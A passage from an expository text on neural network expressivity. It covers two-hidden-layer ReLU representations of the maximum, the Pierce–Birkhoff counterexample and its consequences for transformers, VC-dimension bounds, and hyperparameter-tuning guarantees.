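moves every subtraction outside the outer maximum. A sum of maxima is also a single maximum, taken over all ways of choosing one entry from each. So $f$ is a difference of two maxima, although each may have a huge number of entries.

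We can describe a maximum of linear functions geometrically by representing each function $a_1x_1+\dots+a_nx_n$ by the point $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. The convex hull of these points is a polytope. For a fixed $x$, the maximum of the functions is the largest value of $a_1x_1+\dots+a_nx_n$ as $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ ranges over this polytope, because a linear expression on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. As a function of $x$, this maximum is called the polytope's support function.

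Now cut the polytope in two. For a given $x$, the larger of the two parts' values is the value of the whole. The smaller is the value of the cut. The segment between the best points of the two parts has to cross the cut, where the expression is at least as large as the smaller value, and the cut belongs to both parts, so its value can't be any larger. The support functions therefore satisfy

$$\text{whole}=\text{first part}+\text{second part}-\text{cut}.$$

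For example, $\max(0,x_1,x_2,x_1+x_2)$ corresponds to the unit square. Cutting it along a diagonal gives

$$\max(0,x_1,x_2)+\max(x_1,x_2,x_1+x_2)-\max(x_1,x_2),$$

which at $(1,1)$ is $1+2-1=2$. We can keep cutting until only simplices are left. These are triangles in the plane, tetrahedra in three dimensions, and in general polytopes with $n+1$ corners in $n$ dimensions, so the maxima have at most $n+1$ entries. The theorem gives the same limit when the functions have constant terms.

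### From pairwise maxima to twelve numbers

We now only need a network for the maximum of $n+1$ numbers. For two numbers,

$$\max(s,t)=\max(0,t)-\max(0,-t)+\max(0,s-t),$$

which takes three units in one hidden layer. For more numbers we can run a knockout tournament. Each round takes one hidden layer and halves the number of candidates, so $\lceil\log_2(n+1)\rceil$ hidden layers are enough for every continuous piecewise linear function of $n$ variables. Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee observed this in 2018. For 1,000 variables it gives ten hidden layers.

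Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no network can compute a maximum with fewer layers than the tournament uses, which would mean that the maximum of five numbers needs three hidden layers. *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) lists several partial results that supported the conjecture, including a proof by Haase, Hertrich and Loho for networks whose weights are all integers.

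The conjecture is false for general weights. In work first posted in 2025, Bakaev, Hertrich and others subdivided a simplex to find a network with two hidden layers that computes the maximum of five numbers.

*Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (Rueß, Averkov and colleagues, July 2026) uses a computer search to build a network for twelve input numbers. The network combines blocks of the form $\max(A,B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are each a sum of $k$ pairwise maxima of the inputs. The first hidden layer computes the pairwise maxima, the second compares the sums, and the output is a weighted sum of the blocks, with weights found by the search.

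Reordering the inputs doesn't change their maximum, so we can average each block over all orderings and then check only inputs in increasing order. For those inputs $\max(x_i,x_j)$ is whichever of the two comes later, and each block becomes a linear function plus some ReLU terms. The weights must cancel all the ReLU terms and leave $x_n$, the largest input. This gives a finite system of linear equations, which the program solves in exact fractions. It found a solution for every $n$ from 5 to 12 with $k=\lfloor(n-1)/2\rfloor$.

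This network also gives better bounds for deeper networks. If we replace each input with the maximum of six numbers, each pairwise maximum becomes a maximum of twelve numbers, which takes two hidden layers. Three hidden layers can therefore handle 72 numbers, and each further layer multiplies the count by six.

| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and others | Rueß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
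| 2 | 4 numbers | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found networks for five to eight numbers. For six numbers, a person can now check the result without a computer. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, places the numbers on the corners of a hexagon and proves that

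$$12\max(x_0,\dots,x_5)=2\sum_{i=0}^{5}\mu_i+\sum_{k=1}^{39}\pm|F_k|,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the larger of the two numbers on edge $i$. Each $F_k$ combines maxima over edges and over diagonals that skip one corner. The formula is unchanged when we rotate the hexagon, so we can assume that the largest number is at corner 0, and then the terms cancel in a few short cases. The resulting network has 17 units in its first hidden layer and 41 in its second.

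### Two hidden layers are always enough

Rueß and colleagues conjectured that two hidden layers suffice for every continuous piecewise linear function, but thought a proof was out of reach with current techniques. Three months later, Brunck and colleagues proved it. We can therefore replace any ReLU network, however deep, with one that has two hidden layers and gives exactly the same output for every input. One hidden layer is not always enough, so two is the smallest number that works for every such function.

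The proof uses the link between functions and polytopes. Adding two support functions corresponds to the Minkowski sum of their polytopes, which consists of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. Taking the larger of two support functions corresponds to the convex hull of the two polytopes together. The maximum of two linear functions is a segment, so a sum of pairwise maxima, which takes one hidden layer, is a sum of segments. If the segments point in independent directions, this is a parallelepiped, a slanted box. A second hidden layer can compare that sum with one more linear function $\langle\gamma,x\rangle$:

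$$\max\Bigl(\langle\gamma,x\rangle,\;\sum_i\max(\langle a_i,x\rangle,\langle b_i,x\rangle)\Bigr).$$

The polytope of this function is a pyramid with the parallelepiped as its base and $\gamma$ as its apex. So if we can assemble a simplex by adding and subtracting such pyramids, we have a network with two hidden layers that computes the maximum.

For four numbers we can do this in one cut. A triangular prism is the sum of a triangle and a segment. Cutting a tetrahedron off one end leaves a pyramid with a four-sided base, and the cut is another triangle. The cutting rule gives

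$$\max(0,x_1,x_2,x_3)=\max(0,x_1,x_2)+\max(0,x_3)+\max(x_1,x_2,x_3)-\max\bigl(x_3,\;\max(x_1,x_2)+\max(0,x_3)\bigr).$$

At $(1,1,1)$ the right side is $1+1+1-2=1$. Each term needs at most two hidden layers. The terms other than the pyramid's come from flat polytopes, so they are maxima of fewer numbers. In the general proof, we also ignore lower-dimensional polytopes, because by induction we already have networks for them.

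For $n$ numbers, let $\Delta$ be the simplex with $n$ corners. We enlarge it by a factor of $n$, move its center to the origin, and cut it along the planes $y_i=0$. For $n=3$, this divides the large triangle into three copies of the original triangle, each with a corner at the center, and three parallelograms. We can ignore the parallelograms because each is a sum of two segments. In general, each region with exactly one negative coordinate is a copy of $\Delta$, and every other region is a sum of lower-dimensional simplices.

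To cover these regions, the proof uses one pyramid for each choice of a coordinate $v$, an ordering of the other coordinates, and a set of marked positions in that ordering. Let $y_v=-t$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. The coordinates of $y$ add up to zero, so the other coordinates add up to $t$, and in the chosen order they are the steps of a walk from 0 to $t$. The point $y$ is in the pyramid if every step after the first satisfies the condition for its position. At a marked position, the level just before the step must be between 0 and $t$. At an unmarked position, the step must go down by less than $t$.

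We count a pyramid as negative if it has an odd number of marks. When the walk is between 0 and $t$ and the next step is a fall of less than $t$, both conditions hold, so the marked and unmarked versions cancel. The remaining walks rise whenever they are below $t$ and fall whenever they are above it. Once we fix the order of the rises and the order of the falls, this rule determines the whole walk, so with $s$ positive coordinates there are $s!\,(n-1-s)!$ such walks, all with the same sign. For $y=(-0.8,\,0.6,\,0.5,\,-0.3)$ and $v=1$, there are two, $0\to0.6\to1.1\to0.8$ and $0\to0.5\to1.1\to0.8$.

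When $y_v$ is not the smallest coordinate, the total is zero. The signed number of pyramids covering a point therefore depends only on the signs of its coordinates and is constant on each region. If we ignore the lower-dimensional regions, $n$ copies of $\Delta$ remain, each with weight $\pm(n-1)!$, so dividing by $\pm n!$ gives $\Delta$.

Brunck and colleagues also give a second proof, which builds the boundary of each simplex from the simplices one dimension lower and then fills it with pyramids. They used Claude Opus 5.5 extensively for the direct proof, and Claude Code translated that proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two other groups found proofs at about the same time.

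### What the shallow network costs

The theorem puts no limit on width, so it is consistent with the earlier results on size. A network with two hidden layers still needs an enormous number of units to reproduce a deep network that oscillates very often along a line.

One of the other two proofs gives an explicit network size. In *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, Zimmermann (2026) computes the maximum of $N$ numbers with $\binom N2+N+1$ units in the first hidden layer and $2^{O(N\log N)}$ in the second. He estimates that the recursive construction of Brunck and colleagues needs $2^{\Theta(N^2)}$. For ten numbers, his formula gives 56 units in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, while the tournament needs four hidden layers but only 31 units in total. He also says that extracting the weights is computationally intractable when $N$ is large.

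Networks can be much smaller than the ones Zimmermann's formula gives. For six numbers, the formula gives 22 units in the first layer and 315,872 in the second, while Myrisiotis's network has 17 and 41. We don't know how large the second layer has to be in general.

The best general lower bounds are far smaller. Safran's bound of about $d^2/8$ units for two hidden layers uses the theorem that a graph on $d$ points with more than $d^2/4$ lines contains a triangle. Here the points are the inputs, and a line joins two inputs if no first-layer unit compares them. So if the first layer makes fewer than about $d^2/4$ comparisons, some three inputs are left uncompared, and one more hidden layer can't make up for that. The proof must first remove the constants from the units, which can double the width and so halves the bound. With 100 inputs, a network with two hidden layers must have width at least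 1,224, while the tournament's widest layer has 150 units.

With $h$ hidden layers, Safran's bound is

$$0.1\,d^{\,1+1/(2^{h-1}-1)},$$

so the exponent is down to 8/7 with four hidden layers. The general theorem applies only when $h+1\le\log_2\log_2 d$. For three hidden layers this means at least 65,536 inputs, and for four it means more than four billion.

The shallow networks also need weights with awkward denominators. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert proved that computing the maximum of $n$ numbers takes at least $\lceil\log_p n\rceil$ hidden layers if the prime $p$ divides none of the weights' denominators. A network with two hidden layers therefore needs every prime below $\sqrt n$ to divide at least one denominator. Brunck and colleagues' direct construction divides by $n!$, and they show that the weights can be written with a number of bits polynomial in $n$.

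Computers usually store weights as binary floating-point numbers, whose denominators are powers of two, so the bound applies with $p=3$. The maximum of ten numbers then needs $\lceil\log_3 10\rceil=3$ hidden layers. No network with two hidden layers and ordinary floating-point weights can compute the maximum of ten or more numbers exactly. The deeper tournament network can, because its weights are all 0, 1 or $-1$.

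For fewer numbers, Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, asks which multiples of the maximum a network with two hidden layers and integer weights can compute. For six numbers, the smallest multiple is 2. Halving the output weights of a network that computes this multiple gives the maximum itself, and floating-point numbers can store the halved weights exactly. For seven numbers, the smallest multiple is either 2 or 6, but Cheng does not determine which.

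### Polynomial pieces

If units can also multiply their inputs, a network can compute polynomials, and therefore functions with curved pieces and curved boundaries. We know direct constructions for some of these functions, including finite element functions, the piecewise polynomials on a mesh that engineers use to solve differential equations. *Exact Representation of Piecewise Polynomial Finite Element Functions by Two-Hidden-Layer Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reproduces them exactly, using units that add a threshold function to a ReLU in the first hidden layer and powers of ReLUs in the second. The mesh and the degree determine the hidden weights, and solving linear equations gives the output weights, so the network needs no training.

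A semialgebraic spline is a continuous function that is a polynomial on each set of a finite semi-algebraic partition. The Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture, which has its roots in a 1956 paper, proposed that every semialgebraic spline has the form

$$f=\max_i\min_j f_{ij}$$

for finitely many polynomials $f_{ij}$. We can build all functions of this form with addition, multiplication and ReLUs, and these operations never lead outside it. If the conjecture were true, a network with multiplying units and ReLUs could compute every semialgebraic spline.

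To see what the conjecture requires, take the function that equals $x^2$ for $x\ge0$ and 0 for $x<0$. The formula $\max(0,x^2)$ doesn't work because it is also positive on the left. We need a polynomial that is at least $x^2$ on the right and at most 0 on the left, and $x+x^3$ meets both conditions. So

$$f(x)=\max\bigl(0,\min(x^2,\;x+x^3)\bigr).$$

The extra polynomial switches the piece off where it doesn't belong. The conjecture claimed that such switches always exist.

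The conjecture is true for functions of one or two variables, as mathematicians have known since 1984. It is also true for any number of variables if the pieces are affine, the case Preto and Finger's formula covers. In 2025, Lai and Lim proved it for polynomial pieces of any degree when all the boundaries are flat. *Pierce-Birkhoff Conjecture Is False* (Lai, Lim and Ren, September 2026) gives a counterexample with curved boundaries.

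### A function of 30 variables

The counterexample takes two symmetric $5\times5$ matrices, $X$ and $Y$, as input. A symmetric $5\times5$ matrix has 15 independent entries, so there are 30 variables. Let $P=XY$, and for each pair $i\ne j$ and each choice of sign let

$$q_{ij,\pm}=P_{ii}\pm4P_{ij}.$$

This gives 40 polynomials of degree 2. Let $h$ be the smallest of them. The function is

$$f(X,Y)=\begin{cases}h(X,Y)&\text{if }h(X,Y)>0\text{ and }\det X>0,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

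We first check that $f$ doesn't jump where $\det X$ changes sign. If $h>0$, every diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ is more than four times the absolute value of each of the four other entries in its row, so it is larger than the sum of their absolute values. A matrix with this property in every row is invertible. $X$ is then invertible too, so $\det X\neq0$. Any path from $\det X>0$ to $\det X<0$ must therefore pass through points where $h\le0$, and $f$ is zero there. The set where $h>0$ has separate parts with positive and negative determinants, and $f$ equals $h$ where $\det X>0$ and 0 where $\det X<0$.

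Suppose $f$ had a max-min formula with polynomials $f_{ij}$ of any degree. Multiplying the inputs by $t>0$ multiplies $f$ by $t^2$, so we can evaluate the formula at $tx$, divide by $t^2$, and let $t$ go to zero. Terms of degree 3 or more vanish. If $f_{ij}$ has a nonzero constant term, or if its linear part is nonzero at $x$, then $f_{ij}(tx)/t^2$ goes to plus or minus infinity. Otherwise it goes to the quadratic part of $f_{ij}$ at $x$. The sign of $f(x)$ therefore depends only on the signs of finitely many polynomials of degree at most 2. The determinant of $X$ has degree 5, so including it in the formula wouldn't help.

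We now only have to show that no finite list of polynomials of degree at most 2 can determine whether $f$ is positive. For a small $\varepsilon>0$, take the diagonal matrices

$$X_\pm=\mathrm{diag}(1,1,\varepsilon^2,\varepsilon^2,\pm\varepsilon),\qquad Y_\pm=\mathrm{diag}(\varepsilon^2,\varepsilon^2,1,1,\pm\varepsilon),$$

using the same sign in both. Since $(-\varepsilon)(-\varepsilon)=\varepsilon^2$, the product $XY$ is $\varepsilon^2$ times the identity matrix in both cases. All 40 quadratics equal $\varepsilon^2$ at both points, and so does $h$. But $\det X_\pm=\pm\varepsilon^5$, so $f$ is $\varepsilon^2$ at the first point and 0 at the second.

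These two points alone are not enough, because the last entry of $X$ is $\pm\varepsilon$, so a linear polynomial has different signs at the two points. The proof therefore replaces the pair $(X,Y)$ by $(UXU^{\mathsf T},\,U^{-\mathsf T}YU^{-1})$ for an invertible matrix $U$, which mixes the entries but preserves the product and the sign of the determinant. Both points approach the same limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so any polynomial that is nonzero at the limit has the same sign at both points once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. For almost every $U$, the last entry of $UXU^{\mathsf T}$ is such a polynomial.

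The only polynomials that could still have different signs at the two points are those that are zero at the limit for every $U$. Lai and colleagues prove that, up to degree 2, these are exactly the linear combinations of the entries of $XY$. These also take the same value at both points, because $XY$ is the same at both. For any finite list of polynomials of degree at most 2, we can therefore choose $U$ and $\varepsilon$ so that every polynomial on the list has the same sign at both points, although $f$ is positive at one and zero at the other.

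The authors found the counterexample with a system of AI agents built on several GPT and Claude models, after attempts with single models had failed. The system first produced an example with 72 variables, which the authors reduced to 30 with further help from ChatGPT. The system also found examples with 5, 6, 7, 22 and 24 variables, which are harder to check by hand. Lean proofs confirm the examples with 5, 6, 7, 30 and 72 variables.

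The example with five variables also gives a counterexample for every larger number of variables. The function still has no max-min formula when we add variables it doesn't depend on, because setting those variables to zero in such a formula would give one for the original function. As of September 2026, only the cases of three and four variables were still open.

### Transformers, thresholds and roots

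The counterexample also limits what some transformers, the networks behind current language models, can compute. Their main component, the attention layer, multiplies two affine functions of its input to get scores, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to add up the values of a third affine function. If we turn scores into weights with a ReLU instead of the usual softmax, each weight is either a quadratic polynomial or zero, so the output has pieces of degree at most 3. Lai, Lim and Liu described attention this way in *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (2024).

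Standard transformers also add each layer's input to its output and then rescale the result, a step called "add and norm". Without that step, a ReLU-activated transformer computes a semialgebraic spline. If the Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture had been true, such transformers could also have computed every semialgebraic spline. Lai and colleagues conclude that they can compute every spline with flat boundaries but not every semialgebraic spline. This result concerns exact computation, and continuous functions that approximate $f$ closely on a bounded set are not hard to find. It also doesn't apply directly to standard transformers, which use softmax and rescaling.

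A single threshold unit removes the obstacle. The counterexample is

$$f=\max(0,h)\cdot\mathbf 1[\det X>0],$$

which a network can compute with multiplications, ReLUs and one threshold. The threshold jumps where $\det X=0$, but $\max(0,h)$ is zero there, so the product is continuous. The same method works for every function in Telgarsky's class, because his sum of polynomials and indicators is already a network of multiplying and threshold units. The difficulty comes from building a continuous function out of continuous units only.

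Mis, Lassas and de Hoop (2025), in *Semialgebraic Neural Networks*, take a different approach. They describe a function by an equation that its output must satisfy, and the network solves the equation by following a root. To compute $\sqrt4$, for example, we can start from $y^2=1$, where we know the root $y=1$, and gradually change the equation to $y^2=4$ through $y^2=1+3t$, with $t$ going from 0 to 1. Differentiating with respect to $t$ gives

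$$\frac{dy}{dt}=\frac{3}{2y},$$

and solving this differential equation moves $y$ from 1 to 2. Ten steps of the simplest numerical method give 2.027, and smaller steps or better methods come closer.

These networks can represent every bounded semialgebraic function in the usual, broader sense, including the square root on a bounded interval and the counterexample on any bounded set. They can also represent functions that jump, by following a separate root for each connected part of the graph. In practice, their accuracy depends on the differential equation solver. The authors also show that ordinary deep learning methods can train them.

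## Bounding how many labelings a network can produce

If we fix a finite set of inputs and vary the weights of a network that sorts inputs into two classes, the network can produce only finitely many labelings of those inputs. We can bound their number using sign conditions on the weights.

Suppose we label an input 1 if the network's output is positive and 0 otherwise. There are $2^m$ possible labelings of $m$ inputs. An architecture is the arrangement of units and connections without particular weights. It shatters the $m$ inputs if, for each labeling, some choice of weights produces it. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the architecture shatters. For example, the function $ax+b$ with adjustable $a$ and $b$ shatters any two points on a line. It shatters no three, because it can't be positive at the two outer points but not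 at the middle one, so its VC dimension is 2.

### Cutting up weight space one layer at a time

Bartlett and colleagues bound the VC dimension of a ReLU network by dividing its weight space more finely with each layer. They count the output as a layer, so a network with four hidden layers has $L=5$ layers. Let $k_i$ be the number of units in layer $i$, let $W$ be the total number of weights and constants, and let $W_i$ be the number in layers 1 to $i$. We fix $m$ inputs and treat all $W$ weights and constants as variables.

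1. In the first layer, each unit's pre-activation on each input is an affine function of $W_1$ variables. This gives $mk_1$ polynomials, and Warren's bound allows them at most $2(2emk_1/W_1)^{W_1}$ sign vectors. In each of the resulting regions we know which first-layer units are on for each input.
2. Inside one such region, every pre-activation in the second layer is a polynomial of degree 2 in $W_2$ variables. The polynomials change from region to region, so we apply Warren's bound separately in each and multiply the counts.
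3. We continue in this way. In layer $i$ the polynomials have degree $i$.
4. After the last hidden layer, the network's output on each input is a single polynomial of degree $L$ in each region. One more application of Warren's bound, to these $m$ polynomials, limits the number of labelings within the region.

Multiplying everything, the number of labelings is at most

$$\prod_{i=1}^{L}2\left(\frac{2e\,m\,i\,k_i}{W_i}\right)^{W_i}.$$

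The network from earlier has two inputs, four hidden layers of 16 units, and 881 weights and constants. For 50,000 inputs, the product bounding its number of labelings is about $2^{35{,}700}$. There are $2^{50{,}000}$ conceivable labelings, so the network can't shatter any set of 50,000 inputs.

In general, if the network shatters $m$ inputs, the product must be at least $2^m$. Taking logarithms puts $m$ on both sides, but on the right it appears only inside a logarithm, so large values of $m$ fail. For the network with 881 weights, the inequality first fails at about 34,000 inputs. Bartlett and colleagues also solve it in general:

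$$\text{VC dimension}\le L+\Bigl(\sum_i W_i\Bigr)\log_2\bigl(4eR\log_2(2eR)\bigr),\qquad R=\sum_i i\,k_i.$$

This gives about 38,000 for the same network. Since $\sum_i W_i$ is at most $WL$, the VC dimension of a ReLU network is $O(WL\log W)$, meaning at most a constant times $WL\log W$.

The factor $L$ comes from the weights near the input. A first-layer weight is a variable in every later step, so it counts $L$ times in the sum, while an output weight counts once. In our network the sum is 2,705, so the average weight counts about three times. For units that output only 0 or 1, each weight counts once at any depth, because the units' outputs no longer depend on the weights once we know which units are on.

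### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

Bartlett and colleagues show that the upper bound is nearly the best possible by constructing a network that stores many labels in each weight. The construction refines a technique that Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir used in 1998.

Each input represents a pair $(j,i)$, with $j$ from 1 to $n$ and $i$ from 1 to $m$, so there are $mn$ inputs. For each $j$, the network has one weight $a_j$ whose binary digits are the labels of the pairs $(j,1),\dots,(j,m)$. If the labels for $j=1$ are 1, 0 and 1, then $a_1$ is 0.101 in binary, or 0.625. The first layer selects $a_j$, and the following layers extract its digits one at a time. The leading digit of a number $b$ between 0 and 1 is 1 if $b\ge\tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting this digit from $2b$ leaves a number with the remaining digits, and the network repeats the step. It then returns digit $i$.

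A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot jump at 1/2. But distinct numbers with $m$ binary digits are at least $2^{-m}$ apart, so a steep ramp in the gap just below 1/2 gives the correct first digit for all of them.

With $n=1{,}000$ and $m=10$, the construction has 1,322 weights and constants in 53 layers and shatters 10,000 inputs. Only the 1,000 stored numbers depend on the labels.

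Extracting several digits in one step takes more units but fewer layers. By balancing the two, Bartlett and colleagues reach a VC dimension of $\Omega(WL\log(W/L))$, which matches the upper bound up to a constant factor unless $L$ is nearly as large as $W$. They also prove that extracting more digits per layer can't improve this lower bound. If a network extracts the last digit of every $m$-digit number, its output must oscillate $2^m-1$ times along a line, and counting pieces as in Telgarsky's proof shows that $m$ is at most of order $L\log(W/L)$.

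The table lists the best bounds that Bartlett and colleagues report, up to constant factors, for a fixed number of pieces and degree. The last column gives the largest VC dimension that some architecture is known to reach, so a particular architecture may have a much smaller VC dimension.

| Activation function | Upper bound | Reached by some architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant | $W\log W$ | $W\log W$ |
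| Piecewise linear, such as ReLU | $WL\log W$ | $WL\log(W/L)$ |
| Piecewise polynomial | $WL^2+WL\log W$ | $WL\log(W/L)$ |

The polynomial argument assumes that weights are exact real numbers. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the 881 weights have at most $2^{28{,}192}$ settings. Each setting gives one labeling of a given set of inputs, so the network can shatter at most 28,192 inputs. This is lower than the bound of 34,000 we got from the polynomials. In general, a network with $W$ weights of $b$ bits each has VC dimension at most $bW$, whatever its depth.

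### The shortcut of Goldberg and Jerrum

Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem gives a bound without going through the layers. Suppose we can decide the label of an input from the truth values of $s$ predicates, each a polynomial equation or inequality of degree at most $d$ in the inputs and the $k$ weights. Then the VC dimension is at most

$$2k\log_2(8eds).$$

The proof is short. For $m$ fixed inputs there are $ms$ predicates, which involve $ms$ polynomials in the $k$ weights. The signs of these polynomials determine all the labels. The version of Warren's bound for three signs allows at most $(8edsm/k)^k$ sign vectors, so shattering requires

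$$\frac mk\le\log_2(8eds)+\log_2\frac mk.$$

If $m/k$ is at most $8eds$, the right side is at most $2\log_2(8eds)$, which is the claim. If $m/k$ were larger, the right side would be less than $2\log_2(m/k)$. That would require $m/k<4$, which is impossible because $m/k>8eds>21$.

Bartlett and colleagues illustrate the predicates with a network that has one input, two hidden units and no constants:

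$$y=w_3\max(0,w_1x)+w_4\max(0,w_2x).$$

Two predicates, $w_1x>0$ and $w_2x>0$, determine which units are on. If only the first unit is on, the label depends on whether $w_3w_1x>0$. If only the second is on, it depends on whether $w_4w_2x>0$. If both are on, it depends on whether $w_3w_1x+w_4w_2x>0$. This gives $s=5$ predicates of degree at most $d=3$ in $k=4$ weights, so the bound is $8\log_2(326)$, or about 67.

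The true VC dimension is 2. Scaling $x$ by a positive number scales $y$ by the same number, so any two inputs with the same sign have the same label. The input 0 always has label 0. Therefore, no set of three inputs can have all eight labelings. The two inputs 1 and $-1$ can have all four, because with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-1$ the outputs are $w_3$ and $w_4$.

Some of the gap between 67 and 2 comes from the algebra, since solving the inequality $2^m\le(8edsm/k)^k$ numerically gives 47. Most of the rest arises because Warren's bound allows each new input to bring five new polynomials. Here, every input gives multiples of the same five polynomials, $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3w_1$, $w_4w_2$ and $w_3w_1+w_4w_2$. They have at most $3^5=243$ sign vectors however many inputs we use, so $m$ is at most 7. The remaining gap arises because different sign vectors can give the same labeling. For example, if both units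 are off for an input, the signs of $w_3$ and $w_4$ don't affect its label.

Larger networks have the same kinds of slack, though usually not such extreme coincidences. For a ReLU network with $U$ units, the earlier count of predicates gives $s<2\times3^U$. Taking the logarithm gives a bound of $O(WU)$ on the VC dimension. An architecture that extracts one digit at a time reaches this order, so Bartlett and colleagues write the result as $\Theta(WU)$, meaning that the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant. In a wide network the layer-by-layer bound is smaller. For the 881 weights above, the shortcut gives about 202,000.

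Both arguments fail if a label can flip arbitrarily many times as one weight varies. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives the textbook example $\sin(ax)$, which has one weight and infinite VC dimension. For any fixed $x\ne0$, its sign flips infinitely many times as $a$ grows, so no finite list of polynomial conditions can determine the sign.

### Transformers that copy the best match

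*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) extends the layer-by-layer argument to transformers with hard attention. The input is a sequence of $T$ positions. In each attention head, the query at position $i$ is an affine function of the numbers at that position. Each position up to $i$ has a key and a value, which are also affine functions of the numbers at that position. A position's score is the inner product of its key with the query. Hard attention returns the value at the highest-scoring position, or the average of their values if several positions tie.

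To find out which value a head returns, we compare scores. For positions $p$ and $q$, the difference

$$\langle\text{query}_i,\ \text{key}_p-\text{key}_q\rangle$$

is a polynomial in the weights once the earlier layers' choices are fixed. We record whether it is negative, zero or positive, since a zero means a tie. With $T=1{,}000$ positions, one head needs about 167 million comparisons for each input sequence. But Warren's bound depends on the number of polynomials only through a logarithm once we solve for $m$. The comparisons grow like $T^3$, and the logarithm turns this into a term proportional to $\log T$.

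The degree also grows by only a constant per layer, because once we fix the ranking of the scores, the head passes on a fixed average of values and the scores no longer affect its output. A transformer with $L$ layers and $W$ weights therefore has VC dimension $O(LW\log(TW))$.

To prove the lower bound of $\Omega(LW\log(TW/L))$, Yang and colleagues build input sequences that contain a table of all possible answers. In a sequence of nine positions, for example, eight can store the binary numbers 000 to 111. To give three inputs the labels 1, 0 and 1, a weight stores the address of the entry 101. Attention retrieves that entry, and the network outputs the digit that corresponds to each input. One lookup therefore sets about $\log_2T$ labels, and a deep network can chain $L$ lookups by packing several addresses into one weight.

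A longer context therefore adds little to this measure. With a billion weights, increasing the context from a thousand positions to a million raises $\log(TW)$ by only 25%.

Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for models that write $T'$ tokens of reasoning before the answer. If the training examples include the whole reasoning, a learner that fits every token of it can reach a given accuracy using on the order of $LW\log((T+T')W)$ examples. They also prove that no other way of using the same data needs substantially fewer in the worst case.

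The theorem covers ReLU layers and the "add" half of "add and norm", but not the rescaling. Gated ReLU units, which multiply one number by the ReLU of another, make the polynomial degree grow exponentially with depth, which adds another factor of $L$ to the upper bound. With softmax in place of hard attention, the output is no longer piecewise polynomial, and the best upper bound that Yang and colleagues know of grows as a power of $T$.

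### From labelings to approximation error

A bound on the number of labelings also limits how accurately networks of a given size can approximate smooth functions. The argument, which goes back to Yarotsky in 2017, divides the unit cube in $d$ dimensions into $N^d$ small cubes and places a smooth bump at the center of each. If the functions must have bounded derivatives up to order $n$, a bump of width $1/N$ can have a height of about $N^{-n}$. Each bump can point up or down.

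Suppose one architecture could approximate every function built this way with an error smaller than the height of the bumps. Then its output at each center would have the same sign as the bump there. Since each bump can point up or down independently, the architecture would shatter all $N^d$ centers, so $N^d$ can't exceed its VC dimension $V$. The worst-case error is therefore at least of order $V^{-n/d}$. For ReLU networks $V$ is $O(W^2)$ at any depth, so the error can't fall faster than $W^{-2n/d}$. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) applies the same proof to units that compute $\max(0,z)^k$.

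Yunfei Yang (2024), in *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions*, studies functions of $d$ inputs with $s$ derivatives that are bounded on average. Yang proves that networks of width $w$ with $L$ hidden layers can approximate them with an error of order $(wL)^{-2s/d}$. A fully connected network of this shape has about $w^2L$ weights, so its VC dimension is at most of order $w^2L^2\log(wL)$. The argument above then gives a lower bound on the error that matches Yang's upper bound up to logarithmic factors. With two inputs and one derivative, doubling the depth at fixed width halves the error, while doubling the number of weights at fixed depth reduces it only by a factor of about $\sqrt2$.

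Deep networks reach the faster rate by extracting digits from their weights. In Zhang's construction, the adjustable parameters contain longer binary strings as the network grows, and some of the fixed weights grow exponentially with the number of digits. Zhang points out that with $M$ adjustable parameters of $b$ bits each, the error over the same class can't fall faster than $(Mb)^{-\alpha/D}$, where, as before, $D$ is the number of inputs and $\alpha$ is the smoothness. The fast rates describe what networks with exact weights could represent, but training is unlikely to find such weights.

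### Guarantees for tuning hyperparameters

The same counting applies when the adjustable numbers are settings of a learning method. A hyperparameter is a number we choose before training, such as the strength $\alpha$ of the penalty in ridge regression, which minimizes

$$\|A\theta-b\|^2+\alpha\|\theta\|^2$$

over the model parameters $\theta$. Suppose we face many similar problems, each with its own data $A$ and $b$. We choose the $\alpha$ with the lowest average loss on a sample of these problems and want to know whether it will also do well on new ones.

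Losses are real numbers, so we use the pseudo-dimension instead of the VC dimension. We assign a threshold to each problem and label the problem by whether its loss reaches that threshold. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set of problems that, for some fixed choice of thresholds, we can label in every possible way by varying the hyperparameters. If all losses lie between $-H$ and $H$, a sample of order $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ times the pseudo-dimension is enough to find, with high probability, hyperparameters whose average loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

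The loss after training is a minimum over $\theta$, so it is not directly described by sign conditions on $\alpha$. The minimum is at least $\tau$ exactly when the objective is at least $\tau$ for every $\theta$. A classical theorem lets us remove the "for every $\theta$", a step called quantifier elimination, which leaves sign conditions on $\alpha$ alone. For example, $\theta^2+\alpha\theta+1\ge0$ holds for every $\theta$ exactly when $\alpha^2-4\le0$.

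Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, combined this step with the theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum. Suppose there are $p$ hyperparameters and $d$ model parameters, and the training objective has $T$ polynomial pieces of degree at most $\Delta$ with $M$ boundary polynomials. When we measure the loss by the training objective itself, their bound is

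$$O\bigl(pd\log(M+T+d)+p^2d\log\Delta\bigr).$$

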